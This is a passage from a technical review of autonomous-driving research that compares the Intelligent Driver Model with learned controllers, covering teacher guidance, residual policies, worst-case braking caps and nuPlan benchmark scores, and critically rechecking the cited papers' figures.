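The best evidence that IDM-MOBIL helps in training comes from comparing results with and without this physics-based teacher. Adding it cut test violations from 1.48 to 0.47 per episode and training violations from 39 to 17. With amateur mentors, PE-RLHF had 0.77 violations in testing, compared with 1.88 for HACO, which learns from human takeovers alone. IDM-MOBIL seems to have improved training, but it did not make the trained controller as safe as IDM-MOBIL itself.

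### How far to trust the numbers

Huang and colleagues ran the main PE-RLHF experiment and the IDM-MOBIL test three times each, but ran the sensitivity experiments, including the variants with different physics models, only once. The spreads reported for those variants therefore can't measure how much results vary between training runs. The main results for the learned policies average the highest values seen at the last checkpoint, while those for IDM-MOBIL are plain averages over runs. This difference favours the learned policies on return and success.

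The human effort is also larger than reported. The team says people supplied 7,860 of the 30,000 training steps, but that can't include the 10,000-step warm-up, in which a person drives continuously. Counting both gives nearly 18,000 steps of human driving.

The choice of warm-up driver also affects the results. After 15,000 warm-up steps, networks trained on a person's driving led to a return of about 394 and 0.46 violations. When a trained policy drove the warm-up instead, the return was 378 and there were 0.52 violations, again slightly more than with IDM-MOBIL.

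IDM-MOBIL was also an easy baseline to beat on success rate. Its standstill gap was 10 metres and its time gap 1.5 seconds, so its desired gap at 20 km/h was about 18 metres. MOBIL's braking limit for the new follower was 2 m/s², half the value that Kesting and colleagues suggest. The team deliberately chose cautious values, and IDM-MOBIL did not overtake any vehicles in the tests.

The planner often got stuck behind broken-down vehicles, cones and roadblocks. Huang and colleagues explain that such models mainly consider interactions between moving vehicles. But the formulas can handle a stationary obstacle if the planner treats it as a stationary car. An IDM car waiting ten metres behind the obstacle would then have an acceleration of zero, while an empty lane beside it would allow 2 m/s². This gain is ten times MOBIL's threshold of 0.2 m/s², so the car should change lanes unless another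 car is approaching in that lane. Treating obstacles this way might have given the planner a much higher success rate.

### When the learner falls below its teacher

The team also removed parts of PE-RLHF one at a time. The versions below all keep the choice between the person and IDM-MOBIL.

| Version | Average return | Success rate | Safety violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PE-RLHF | 391 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
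| Fewer human takeovers | 248 | 0.58 | 2.41 |
| No cosine-based takeover cost | 172 | 0.46 | 2.93 |
| No attempt to minimize takeovers | 157 | 0.32 | 3.67 |

Two versions have lower returns than IDM-MOBIL's 206, but the shortfalls are not conclusive because each result comes from one run and IDM-MOBIL's return has a standard deviation of 35. The difference in violations is conclusive. At 2.4 to 3.7 per episode, violations are five to seven times IDM-MOBIL's, far beyond any spread reported for it.

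Theorem 3 also applies to these versions, because they use the same rule as the full version to choose between teachers. The difference is in how the learner used the corrections. Huang and colleagues suggest that without a penalty for takeovers, the learner comes to depend on them. It can then drive acceptably in training, where a teacher always steps in, but badly in tests without a teacher.

Reducing the number of takeovers was also harmful, which is consistent with IDM-MOBIL acting only when the person does. An IDM that could intervene on its own would not have this weakness, but it would need a rule for when to intervene.

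### Letting the teacher decide when to intervene

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) described such a rule a year earlier. In it, an imperfect teacher supervises a learner, called the student. PE-RLHF's ensemble and first two theorems closely follow this work, but an important difference is that the networks of Xue and colleagues learn the teacher's own action values. They learn these from drives by the teacher with random noise added to its actions. Drives by the IDM would need such noise too.

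The teacher takes over in either of two cases:

- Its own action is better than the student's by more than ε, according to the average of the networks.
- The networks disagree too much about the student's action.

If the values are exact, the combined driver's return is at most ε/(1 − γ) below the teacher's, and this shortfall shrinks if the teacher intervenes more. PE-RLHF lacks this kind of guarantee, although the guarantee also covers only the combined driver in training.

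Xue and colleagues illustrate the advantage of comparing values instead of actions with a car stuck behind a slower one. A cautious teacher would keep following, while the student would overtake. If the teacher intervened whenever the student's action differed from its own, the student could never practise overtaking. Comparing values lets the student try, as long as the manoeuvre looks good enough even if the teacher has to finish it.

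The experiments used MetaDrive, with 100 training scenes, 50 test scenes and four training runs per method. The teachers were neural networks saved at three stages of training, so one drove well, one moderately and one poorly. Students converged within 200,000 steps whichever teacher they had, and achieved higher returns than the moderate and poor teachers. With a comparison method, in which the teacher intervened when its action differed from the student's, students' returns stayed close to those of these two teachers. None of the teachers was the IDM, but the tested method makes no assumption about how the teacher works.

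The authors also derived a limit on collisions. If η is the weight of one unit of collision cost in the combined reward, the cost of the combined driver exceeds the teacher's by at most

(1 − β)ε / (η(1 − γ)) + (J_b − J_t) / η

where J_b and J_t are the returns of the combined driver and the teacher, and β is the weighted rate of intervention. The second term grows as the student improves. With η at 10, a gain of 100 points in return would allow ten more units of collision cost, unless the designer raises η. The limit therefore becomes less useful as the system surpasses its teacher. The method also needs a reward function, which PE-RLHF was designed to avoid giving the learner.

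### Outgrowing a simple rule

In the overtaking study by Zhang and colleagues, the student clearly outperformed its rule-based teacher, though in one narrow situation. The teacher slows down and escapes through the gap behind a neighbouring slow car. It succeeded every time without a collision and earned an average reward of 24.7. The student also succeeded every time without a collision, but it earned 44.9 and drove about 1 m/s faster.

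The student's reward was less consistent than the teacher's, with a standard deviation of 12.6 compared with 0.4. If the student's figure measures variation between individual drives and its rewards are roughly normally distributed, about one in twenty of its drives scored below the teacher's average.

The form of the guidance mattered greatly. Penalizing the student for straying from the teacher's choices, without using the recordings, gave a success rate of zero. Two methods that learned from the recordings through imitation or cautious offline training also failed, although every recorded drive escaped the slow cars. The successful version gave each recorded action a bonus of 2 points, a strong push towards the teacher's behaviour, since a step at the ideal speed normally earns just under 1. This push weakened as the recordings dropped out of the training data.

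The learner may have needed this push partly because of its discount factor. Zhang and colleagues used γ = 0.8 with two decisions a second, so a reward five seconds away counts 11% as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away about 1%. This discourages overtaking, which means braking now to reach a high speed several seconds later. Plain reinforcement learning might have found the manoeuvre with a larger γ, which would have made some of the teacher's help unnecessary.

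### The same teacher with different results

In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained students to change lanes on a simulated highway. The teacher was a neural network rather than a rule, trained in a simpler environment and rewarded only for covering distance. It took over for the rest of a drive once the time headway to a nearby car became too short. As the student needed fewer takeovers, the system lowered the headway at which it intervened.

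Training also penalized actions that the teacher would rarely choose, more strongly while the student was unsafe. It gave less weight to the teacher's actions when they were very unlike the student's own.

| Driver in medium traffic | Average reward | Share of drives with a crash | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 30.4 | 0.01 | 18.8 |
| Student, full method | 47.3 | 0.01 | 21.8 |
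| Student, takeover rule not adapted | 47.0 | 0.06 | 19.3 |
| Student, takeover rule not adapted and neither further mechanism | 37.3 | 0.39 | 20.1 |

With the full method, the student kept the teacher's low crash rate and earned much more reward. With the same teacher and the simplest form of intervention, the student crashed in 39% of drives but still earned more reward than the teacher, so a floor on average reward would have accepted it.

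The team derived a bound on how far the combined driver's return can differ from the teacher's, and states that the bound guarantees neither steady improvement nor compliance with the safety limit. This description is more accurate than the one attached to PE-RLHF. Both sets of ablations show that a safe teacher can produce an unsafe student, so the finished policy needs its own test against the teacher, with collisions counted separately.

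The full method's crash rate also depended on the test traffic. It was 1% when the simulated cars around the student followed the IDM and MOBIL, but 9% with recorded cars from a Californian freeway. Recorded cars can't react to the student's car, so some of these crashes might not have happened with real drivers, who would have braked. The freeway comparison does not include the teacher, so it doesn't show whether the student still matched the teacher there.

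## Learned corrections to the model and hard limits on acceleration

A policy trained with a safe teacher can still crash without the teacher. Several research groups therefore keep a physical formula in the car and use it to restrict the learner at every time step. A residual policy adds a learned correction to the formula's acceleration. A cap lets the learner choose any acceleration up to a limit, so it can always brake harder but is sometimes prevented from speeding up.

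### What a limit on the correction achieves

If the correction is limited to 1 m/s², a badly trained network can add at most 3 m/s of speed and reduce the gap by at most 4.5 metres in three seconds, as calculated earlier. The extra speed does more harm than the lost gap, because a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s and 44.1 metres from 23 m/s. Together, the longer stopping distance and the smaller gap reduce the safety margin by about 15 metres.

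This calculation assumes that the formula's own command stays the same. In fact the IDM brakes harder as the gap shrinks, which limits the damage. In steady traffic, the IDM's acceleration and the correction c must add up to zero, which gives a gap of

s = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)^δ + c/a).

With the earlier example's settings and a speed of 20 m/s, the equilibrium gap is 34 metres without a correction, 26 metres with a constant correction of 1 m/s², and 16 metres with one of 5 m/s². The IDM's repulsion term grows without limit as the gap closes, but the correction is bounded, so the car never touches its leader if it can brake as hard as the formula requires.

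A designer should apply the brake limit after adding the learned correction to the IDM's output. After the cut-in described earlier, the raw formula commands 16 m/s² of braking. A correction of +1 m/s² reduces this to 15, and a car with a limit of 8 m/s² still brakes at 8. If the software first limits the IDM to 8 and then adds the correction, the car brakes at only 7, and stopping from 20 m/s takes 28.6 metres instead of 25.

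### A correction on top of a linear controller

Long, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Physics Enhanced Residual Policy Learning (PERPL) for safety cruising in mixed traffic*, built a residual policy for cars that exchange data by radio. Its base is a linear controller, simpler than the IDM, which the study uses only to drive the simulated human cars. The linear controller adds 0.62 m/s² of acceleration for every metre the gap exceeds its target and 0.37 m/s² for every metre per second the leader is faster. A neural network adds a correction to this acceleration, and a safety barrier then changes the sum as little as possible to keep the headway between one and three seconds.

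The team trained the system on recorded freeway drives in which the leader's acceleration stayed within ±3 m/s². They tested it on similar drives and on drives altered to include harder braking and acceleration. Each set had 100 drives of 50 seconds. The errors below are root-mean-square deviations from a target headway of two seconds.

| Controller | Error, ordinary drives (s) | Error, extreme drives (s) | Time with barrier active, extreme drives |
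|---|---|---|---|
| Linear controller alone | 0.37 | 1.73 | 0% |
| Neural network alone | 0.17 | 2.43 | 7.9% |
| PERPL | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0% |

On ordinary drives, the network did nearly as well alone as with the linear controller. On extreme drives, the network alone had almost six times PERPL's error. In one of these, the leader braked at 2.7 m/s². PERPL braked at about 3 m/s², but the network alone braked at only 1.7 m/s², and its headway shrank to the one-second limit. This supports the main argument for residual policies, that the formula still responds in proportion to the error when the network encounters unfamiliar conditions.

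The barrier protects much less than its name implies. When the network's headway reached one second, the barrier commanded 12.1 m/s² of braking, about 50% more than the 8 m/s² that Kesting and colleagues consider physically possible. This happens because a minimum headway takes no account of closing speed until it is too late to brake normally. To hold the headway at one second, the car has to lose speed as fast as the gap shrinks, so a closing speed of 12 m/s requires 12 m/s² of braking.

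The zero activations are also hard to reconcile with the errors. If the headway always stays between one and three seconds, it can't be more than one second from the target, but the linear controller's error was 1.73 seconds. Headway is distance divided by speed and becomes very long when a car has almost stopped, so the barrier probably did not enforce the upper limit at low speeds.

Long and colleagues also tested a line of ten cars, three of which had the automated controller. PERPL's headway error was 0.20 seconds, slightly lower than the network alone at 0.23 seconds. The linear controller's error was 0.44 seconds.

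### Using the IDM to predict other cars

A residual method can also use the IDM without letting it control the ego car. *Traffic expertise meets residual RL* (Sheng, Huang and Chen, 2024) uses it to predict how traffic reacts. A neural network learns to correct these predictions, and the RL controller trains in the resulting simulated traffic as well as in the main simulator. Because errors accumulate, the system simulates fewer steps ahead when the predictions are less accurate.

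The ego car follows a base controller from field experiments on stop-and-go traffic, plus a learned correction. The base controller calculates a target speed from the car's recent average speed, the gap and the leader's speed. The network's output function keeps the correction within fixed bounds, and the permitted acceleration is between −1 and 1 m/s². If the correction can use that whole range, it can cancel the base controller's command completely, so the bound does not protect against a bad network.

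The aim was to smooth traffic. On a ring road with 22 cars, one of them automated, the cars averaged 4.0 m/s, compared with 3.4 m/s when the same learning algorithm started from scratch. The corresponding averages were 6.4 and 1.8 m/s on a figure-of-eight road with a crossing in the middle, and 17.4 and 15.3 m/s on a motorway with a slip road. When the automated car used the IDM instead, stop-and-go waves persisted on all three roads.

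Sheng and colleagues left out detailed safety figures because collision rates were low for every method, which they attribute to learners restricted to ±1 m/s² tending to drive slowly when they drive badly. That is plausible on the ring road, where a car at 4 m/s can stop within eight metres at 1 m/s². On the motorway, stopping from 17.4 m/s at that rate takes about 150 metres, so a car with this limit depends on the traffic ahead never stopping suddenly.

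*Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives physical models an even weaker role. The IDM predicts where the cars ahead will be over the next two seconds, and a neural network trained on German motorway recordings refines that prediction. MOBIL and another network trained on the same kind of recordings each estimate how suitable a lane change would be. The learner receives all of these outputs as extra observations. It then chooses a lane every two seconds and an acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s² every tenth of a second, and neither choice has to follow the IDM or MOBIL.

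| Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| IDM with MOBIL | 146.6 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 152.5 | 3.4% |
| With lane-change estimates | 157.3 | 2.6% |
| With lane-change estimates and predicted paths | 159.4 | 0.1% |

The predicted paths account for most of the improvement in safety. They also helped when a car 100 to 300 metres ahead braked to a stop. The full system crashed in 1.0% of these tests, while two other learned controllers crashed in 24 to 25%. The comparison did not include the IDM.

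Fang and colleagues write that a collision rate of 0.1% matches the IDM's record. But the simulated road is only 420 metres long, so 0.1% is about one crash every 420 kilometres. The reward does little to discourage collisions. Each one subtracts 100 points, and driving at the top permitted speed adds one point per step, so ten seconds (100 steps) at that speed offset a crash.

Giving a learner physical knowledge does not reliably make it safer. One of the rival controllers in the main test also used MOBIL and crashed in 2.7% of drives, while another with no physical model crashed in 1.4%. Their learning algorithms also differed, so MOBIL may not have caused the higher crash rate. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) reports that other researchers have given the learner the IDM's acceleration as an observation or built the IDM's settings into the reward. These designs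 have the same weakness, because nothing restricts the command the car executes.

### Blending two commands

The controller in *Longitudinal Control of Automated Vehicles* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies a weighted average of the accelerations from the IDM and a learned policy. An indicator called velocity response time identifies risky outputs of the learned policy and sets the weights. In simulations, the blend improved safety and damped traffic disturbances more than either the IDM or the learned policy alone.

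Averaging the two commands can still produce much weaker braking than the IDM's when the car needs to brake hard. For the car at 25 m/s, the IDM brakes at 4.3 m/s². If the learned policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² and the two commands have equal weight, the car brakes at only 1.65 m/s². In an emergency in which the IDM brakes at 8 m/s², the same policy would reduce the braking to 3.5 m/s² and more than double the stopping distance. The blend's safety therefore depends on the indicator giving the IDM all the weight in time.

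Other hybrids also face the problem of when to intervene. In *Adaptive hybrid car following strategy using cooperative adaptive cruise control*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues call this the key challenge for methods that use a rule to set a lower limit on performance. They criticize the usual fixed coefficient for adapting badly to complex traffic. *Physics-informed reinforcement learning-based car-following control model for autonomous vehicles* (2025) combines a learner with three classical car-following models. In the tested drives, its minimum time to collision was 0.3 seconds longer than that of the classical models, but this improvement does not limit what the learner can do.

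### The worst-case braking rule

The simplest cap is the IDM's own acceleration. The car executes the learned command or the IDM's, whichever is lower. The cap keeps the IDM's protection against hitting the leader, because the car never accelerates more than the formula would in the same situation. But the learner can then only be more cautious than the IDM, so it can't correct the IDM's excessive braking, even though doing so is one of the main reasons for using a learner.

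A less restrictive cap starts from the worst thing the leader can do, which is to brake as hard as possible until it stops. If its speed is v_L and its hardest braking d_L, it travels another v_L²/(2d_L) metres. The ego car travels at its speed v for a delay r before its brakes act, and then needs v²/(2d_E) metres to stop. To avoid a collision, the gap g must be at least the difference:

g ≥ v·r + v²/(2d_E) − v_L²/(2d_L)

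With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² for both cars, an ego car at 25 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s needs 12.5 + 52.1 − 33.3 = 31.25 metres. A gap of 40 metres is therefore safe under this rule, although the IDM brakes there at more than twice its comfortable rate. Solving the inequality for v gives the highest safe speed,

v_max = −r·d_E + √(r²d_E² + 2d_E·(g + v_L²/(2d_L))),

which is 26.8 m/s at a gap of 40 metres. The learner could even accelerate slightly.

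The rule also removes the IDM's overreaction to a harmless cut-in. When a car pulls in ten metres ahead and both are travelling at 80 km/h, the ego car has to slow by about 0.3 m/s to reach the highest safe speed, whereas the raw IDM formula gives a deceleration of 16 m/s².

If the gap is long enough at the start, this rule always leaves the car a permitted action, which is to brake fully. A minimum headway does not guarantee this. Suppose the gap is just long enough and the leader starts braking as hard as it can. If the ego car also brakes fully after its delay, each car's remaining stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance it travels, so the gap stays just long enough. If the leader brakes less, the gap is longer than it needs to be.

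The required gap depends strongly on the assumptions. These figures are for the same two speeds, 25 and 20 m/s.

| Delay (s) | Ego car's braking (m/s²) | Leader's braking (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 6 | 21.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 31.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 39.6 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 6 | 43.8 |

The formula can also give too short a gap if the ego car can brake much harder than the leader. Suppose the ego car travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the leader travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With no delay, the formula requires a gap of 6.25 metres. But the ego car gains 12.5 metres on the leader before their speeds match, so they collide while both are still moving. The formula avoids this error if it assumes the ego car brakes no harder than the leader.

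### Why time to collision is a poor limit

Many learned controllers instead measure safety by time to collision. *SAINT-ACC* (2021) points out that the usefulness of this measure depends on the threshold the designer chooses, and that advanced learned cruise-control systems, such as Zhu and colleagues', used a fixed threshold.

No fixed time-to-collision threshold works at all speeds. A 25-metre gap that closes at 5 m/s gives a time to collision of five seconds. With the 0.5-second delay and 6 m/s² of braking, an ego car at 10 m/s behind a leader at 5 m/s needs only 11 metres, so it is safe. At 35 and 30 m/s, the same gap and closing speed are dangerous because the ego car needs 45 metres. A threshold low enough for town driving would allow crashes on the motorway. No threshold detects tailgating when both cars travel at the same speed, because the gap is not closing.

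In *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Reinforcement-Learning-Based Car-Following for AVs*, ElSamadisy, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this criticism in a simulator. A learned controller based on a time-to-collision threshold crashed in both training and testing. Their own controller, SECRM, learns to drive efficiently and smoothly within a cap derived from the worst-case braking rule. They found that it was safe in ordinary driving and emergency braking, and that its efficiency and comfort compared favourably with the IDM's.

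### A learner that drives at the limit

*SECRM-2D* (Shi, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to lane changes and derived the rule from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. At each step, usually a tenth of a second, the controller calculates the highest speed from which the ego car could still stop two metres behind its leader. The maximum permitted acceleration is the difference between that speed and the current speed, divided by the length of the step.

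For a lane change, the rule must hold both between the ego car and its new leader and between the new follower and the ego car. In the earlier MOBIL example, the new follower approaches at 30 m/s while the ego car travels at 25 m/s. If the follower needs one second to react and both cars can brake at 6 m/s², the required gap is about 55 metres. The rule therefore allows the change when the follower is 60 metres back and forbids it at 50, as MOBIL did. However, MOBIL checks how hard the follower must brake for the lane change itself, whereas this rule checks whether the follower could stop in time if the ego car then braked in an emergency.

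SECRM-2D had no crashes in training or testing, including during merging, freeway exits and emergency braking. Learned controllers from earlier work sometimes crashed, even though their rewards included safety. SECRM-2D's lack of crashes is good evidence that the software applies the rule correctly, but it is little evidence of safety on real roads, where other cars may brake harder than the designer assumed.

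This matters because the reward encourages the car to drive as close to the highest safe speed as possible. In steady traffic with equal brakes, the smallest safe gap is v·r plus two metres, or five metres at 30 m/s with a delay of 0.1 seconds. At that gap, if the ego car can brake at 6 m/s² and the leader brakes at 6.2, the ego car hits it at about 2 m/s. If the leader brakes at 8, the required gap is almost 24 metres, and a car following at five metres has a severe impact. An engineer can prevent this by assuming a longer delay, weaker brakes for the ego car and stronger ones for the leader, but the cap does not detect when those numbers are wrong.

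The mathematical guarantee holds only if the software replaces any acceleration command above the cap before the car executes it. Shi and colleagues call their constraints hard, but state that they enforce them through cost functions. If those functions are used only in training, the network may still exceed the cap in an unfamiliar situation.

### Penalties in training

In *Increasing the Safety of Adaptive Cruise Control Using Physics-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Jurj, Grundt and colleagues used the IDM as prior knowledge when training a cruise-control learner with penalties. They then tested lines of cars behind a braking leader, with and without this physical guidance.

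| Leader's deceleration setting | First collision, with guidance | First collision, without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10th car | 1st car |
| 0.75 | None | 1st car |
| 0.71 | None | 6th car |
| 0.7 | None | None |

Guidance clearly helped, but at the highest setting it did not prevent a collision.

The team's search for good training settings also shows why collision counts should be reported with a measure of spacing. Of the 16 settings listed without a penalty, 12 produced no collisions, but the cars avoided them by hardly following the leader. Their average distance to it ranged from 161 to 819 metres across the 12 settings, and was more than 700 in most. With the "symmetric" penalty, the settings without collisions mostly gave average distances of 90 to 175 metres, which is still far but closer to ordinary driving.

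### Shields with a risk budget

A runtime shield checks each learned action before the car executes it and replaces any action that fails. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, bases the check on a budget of risk for the whole drive. Each action is assigned a risk value that rises when the car comes too close to other vehicles. The permitted risk at each step is the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps, reduced in dense or fast-changing traffic. If the learned action exceeds this limit, the shield chooses the available action with the lowest predicted risk.

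Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in traffic conditions. The shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7% without retraining the learned policy. But in merging traffic with the greatest changes, the collision rate fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%.

The shield guarantees that no action exceeds the permitted cost, provided an acceptable alternative always exists. Under the worst-case braking rule, full braking is always such an alternative. A minimum current gap doesn't guarantee one, because a fast car can satisfy it and still be unable to stop in time.

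The budget also allows a car that has driven carefully to take greater risks later, although a gap that is too short to stop in is equally dangerous at any point in the drive. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the shield at first permits a cost of 0.1 per step, before any reduction for traffic. If the car has used only 2 after 50 steps, the limit rises to 0.16.

### Where the collision guarantee holds

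Of these methods, only a cap based on worst-case braking can guarantee that an ego car with realistic brakes will not hit the car ahead. The guarantee holds only if speed and gap are measured correctly, the delay is no longer than assumed, the ego car brakes at least as hard as assumed, and the leader brakes no harder than assumed. The starting gap must also be large enough, and the software must enforce the cap. Residual corrections, blends, predictions and penalties keep the learner close to a sensible driver or teach it to behave like one, but testing has to show that they are safe.

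Even the worst-case guarantee can lapse when another car cuts in. If a car travelling at 20 m/s pulls in 15 metres ahead of an ego car travelling at 25 m/s, the gap is less than half the required 31 metres. Full braking after half a second avoids a collision as long as the other car holds its speed, because the ego car closes the gap by only about 4.6 metres. If the other car brakes hard at the same moment, they collide. A designer can reduce this risk only by anticipating the cut-in, and the kind of prediction that Fang and colleagues use could help.

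The rule also assumes that the leader needs some distance to stop. If the leader hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, an ego car at 25 m/s needs a gap of about 65 metres instead of 31. The cap limits only acceleration, so it doesn't prevent a learner from braking hard for no reason and causing the car behind to hit it. Preventing that would require a separate limit on unnecessary braking, which the worst-case rule must override whenever it requires the car to slow down.

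A residual policy and a worst-case cap work well together. The IDM plus a bounded correction can supply the ordinary command, and the cap can override it when the gap becomes too short. PERPL already has this structure, and replacing its one-second headway limit with the worst-case rule would make the cap intervene early enough for ordinary brakes to stop the car.

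## The Intelligent Driver Model as the benchmark to beat

Most learned controllers have no mathematical guarantee of safety, so researchers justify them with tests, usually against the IDM. The learned controller performs much better than the IDM in some tests, slightly better in others and worse in others still. Much of this variation comes from the road layout, the IDM's settings and the behaviour of the surrounding cars.

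### Following the car ahead

Martin Treiber, one of the IDM's inventors, later worked with Fabian Hart and Ostap Okhrin to test it against a learned controller. In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, they fitted the IDM to a recording of one car following another on main roads in Naples, choosing the settings that best reproduced the follower's gaps. These were a time gap of 0.83 seconds, a standstill gap of 4.9 metres, a maximum acceleration of 4.32 m/s², comfortable braking of 2.34 m/s² and a desired speed of 33.7 m/s. The learned controller's reward used the same settings, for example to define the ideal gap, but the controller trained only behind leaders with randomly generated speeds.

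On the Naples drive, the learner's total reward was 2% higher than the IDM's, and its squared error in reproducing the real driver's gaps was 7% lower. The lower error is more impressive, because the IDM had been calibrated to minimize that same error. Nobody tuned the IDM to maximize the reward, and doing so might have eliminated the learner's 2% lead.

The team also compared the learner and the IDM behind 15 recorded lead vehicles, this time with round-number settings such as a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s². The lowest time to collision was 1.99 seconds for the learner and 2.04 seconds for the IDM. Each figure comes from a single moment, so the two are practically equal on this measure.

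*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test. Its planner uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded human driving instead of taking one from a designer. The planner generates 50 to 150 possible trajectories, discards those that fail a safety filter and picks the one with the highest inferred reward. The filter assumes that the planner's car follows a trajectory for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while every other car brakes at 3.5 m/s². A trajectory passes only if the gap never falls below 1.5 metres. This allows for firm braking by a car ahead, but not for an emergency stop at 8 m/s².

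The test consisted of 3,000 ten-second drives in Las Vegas traffic, without lane changes. The other cars replayed their recorded movements.

| Driver | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner with safety filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.815 | 0.971 |
| Learned planner without filter | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.830 | 0.986 |
| IDM | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.898 | 0.987 |
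| Constant speed | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.992 | 0.902 |

The learned planner had fewer collisions, while the IDM gave a more comfortable ride and made slightly more progress. If the collision rates are shares of drives, a car that never reacts to traffic finishes 84% of them without a collision, so most of the drives were easy. On the same reading, the IDM would collide once every 33 minutes of driving. The rate is that high partly because the other cars are replayed from recordings and can't react to the ego car.

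Phan-Minh and colleagues also drove the learned planner on the Las Vegas Strip with a safety driver. Without the filter, the planner drove 8.8 of 11 miles, and the safety driver intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the test rules required it. They did not test the IDM on the road.

### Junctions, roundabouts and emergencies

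The IDM does much worse when the danger comes from the side. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the paper's own learned controller, GTR2L, and with earlier ones. GTR2L predicts how nearby cars will respond to one another and penalizes actions with a high predicted risk. The IDM car followed a fixed lane rule, and the researchers list no settings for it.

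One test had two traffic-light junctions 470 metres apart in dense traffic. The other was a long route with a roundabout, a motorway slip road and junctions without lights.

| Controller | Success, two junctions | Collision rate, two junctions | Success, long route | Collision rate, long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
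| FNI-RL (best of the earlier learned controllers) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| GTR2L | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

At the two junctions, the IDM beat all four earlier learned controllers on success and collisions, and matched GTR2L on collisions. On the long route it came last and ran red lights in 22% of drives, compared with 1% in the first test. The formula treats a red light as a stationary car, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers connected the IDM to the route.

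Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. GTR2L's collision rate is 0.01 in the first test and below 0.01 in the second according to the text, but 0.03 and 0.05 in the results table. The study also ranks controllers by a driving score, which is 0.8 times the success rate plus 0.2 times speed as a share of the maximum. With a success rate of 0.74, soft actor-critic could score at most 0.79 without exceeding the maximum speed, but its reported score is 0.84, so the success and collision rates are a better guide than the driving score.

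Hu and colleagues also tested ten licensed human drivers in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors. The drivers did two tasks: a left turn across oncoming cars and pedestrians, and a motorway drive on which the car ahead suddenly stopped or another car cut in. GTR2L had the highest success rate in both, and the human drivers did noticeably worse than GTR2L on the motorway. People with only a short training session may brake later in a simulator than in their own cars, so this is weak evidence that GTR2L is safer than human drivers on the road. The motorway task is mostly braking for a car ahead, which the IDM was designed for, but Hu and colleagues discuss no IDM result for it.

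### The nuPlan results

The best-known comparison uses nuPlan, the driving logs that Guan and Li also used. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A simulator starts from a recorded scene, and the planner being tested controls the ego car, usually for 15 seconds. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or follow the IDM along the centre of their lanes. Pedestrians and cyclists always replay their recorded movements.

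Each drive earns a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × (product of penalty factors) × (5·C + 5·P + 4·L + 2·K) / 16

Here C is the score for time to collision, P for progress, L for keeping to the speed limit and K for comfort. An at-fault collision with another vehicle sets a penalty factor to zero, which makes the whole score zero.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested several planners on 1,118 of these scenes. The plain IDM scored 76 with replayed traffic and 77 with traffic driven by IDM, while the best learned planner, which imitated human driving, scored 73 and 72. Until then, most studies of learned planners had compared them only with each other, so nobody had noticed that IDM, which dates from 2000, was ahead.

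The team then built a stronger planner, PDM-Closed, around the IDM. It works in five steps:

1. Predict that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction.
2. Run the IDM with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along three parallel paths one metre apart. This gives 15 candidate trajectories.
3. Simulate four seconds of each.
4. Score them with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's own, and choose the best.
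5. Brake hard if even the best is likely to cause a collision within two seconds.

PDM-Closed scored 93 and 92 without any learning. With IDM traffic, its score fell to 86 when the predictions were removed and to 88 when it used only one target speed. A version with a learned addition won the 2023 nuPlan competition, but the addition changed only the later part of the planned path, which hardly affects the driving. The good driving scores therefore came from the IDM-based part.

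Reinforcement learning has since caught up. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on 500 million simulated steps with a reward based mainly on how much of the route it completed. They trained a second version on a billion steps with a reward that used the weights from nuPlan's score. The planner in *Plan-R1* (2025) first learns to imitate human drivers and then improves through reinforcement learning, which stopped it from copying their speeding. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reran that planner and confirmed its published scores.

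| Planner | Score, replayed traffic | Score, IDM traffic | Collision score, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 75.6 | 77.3 | 88.6 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 | 95.9 |
| Plan-R1, imitation only | 85.5 | 81.0 | – |
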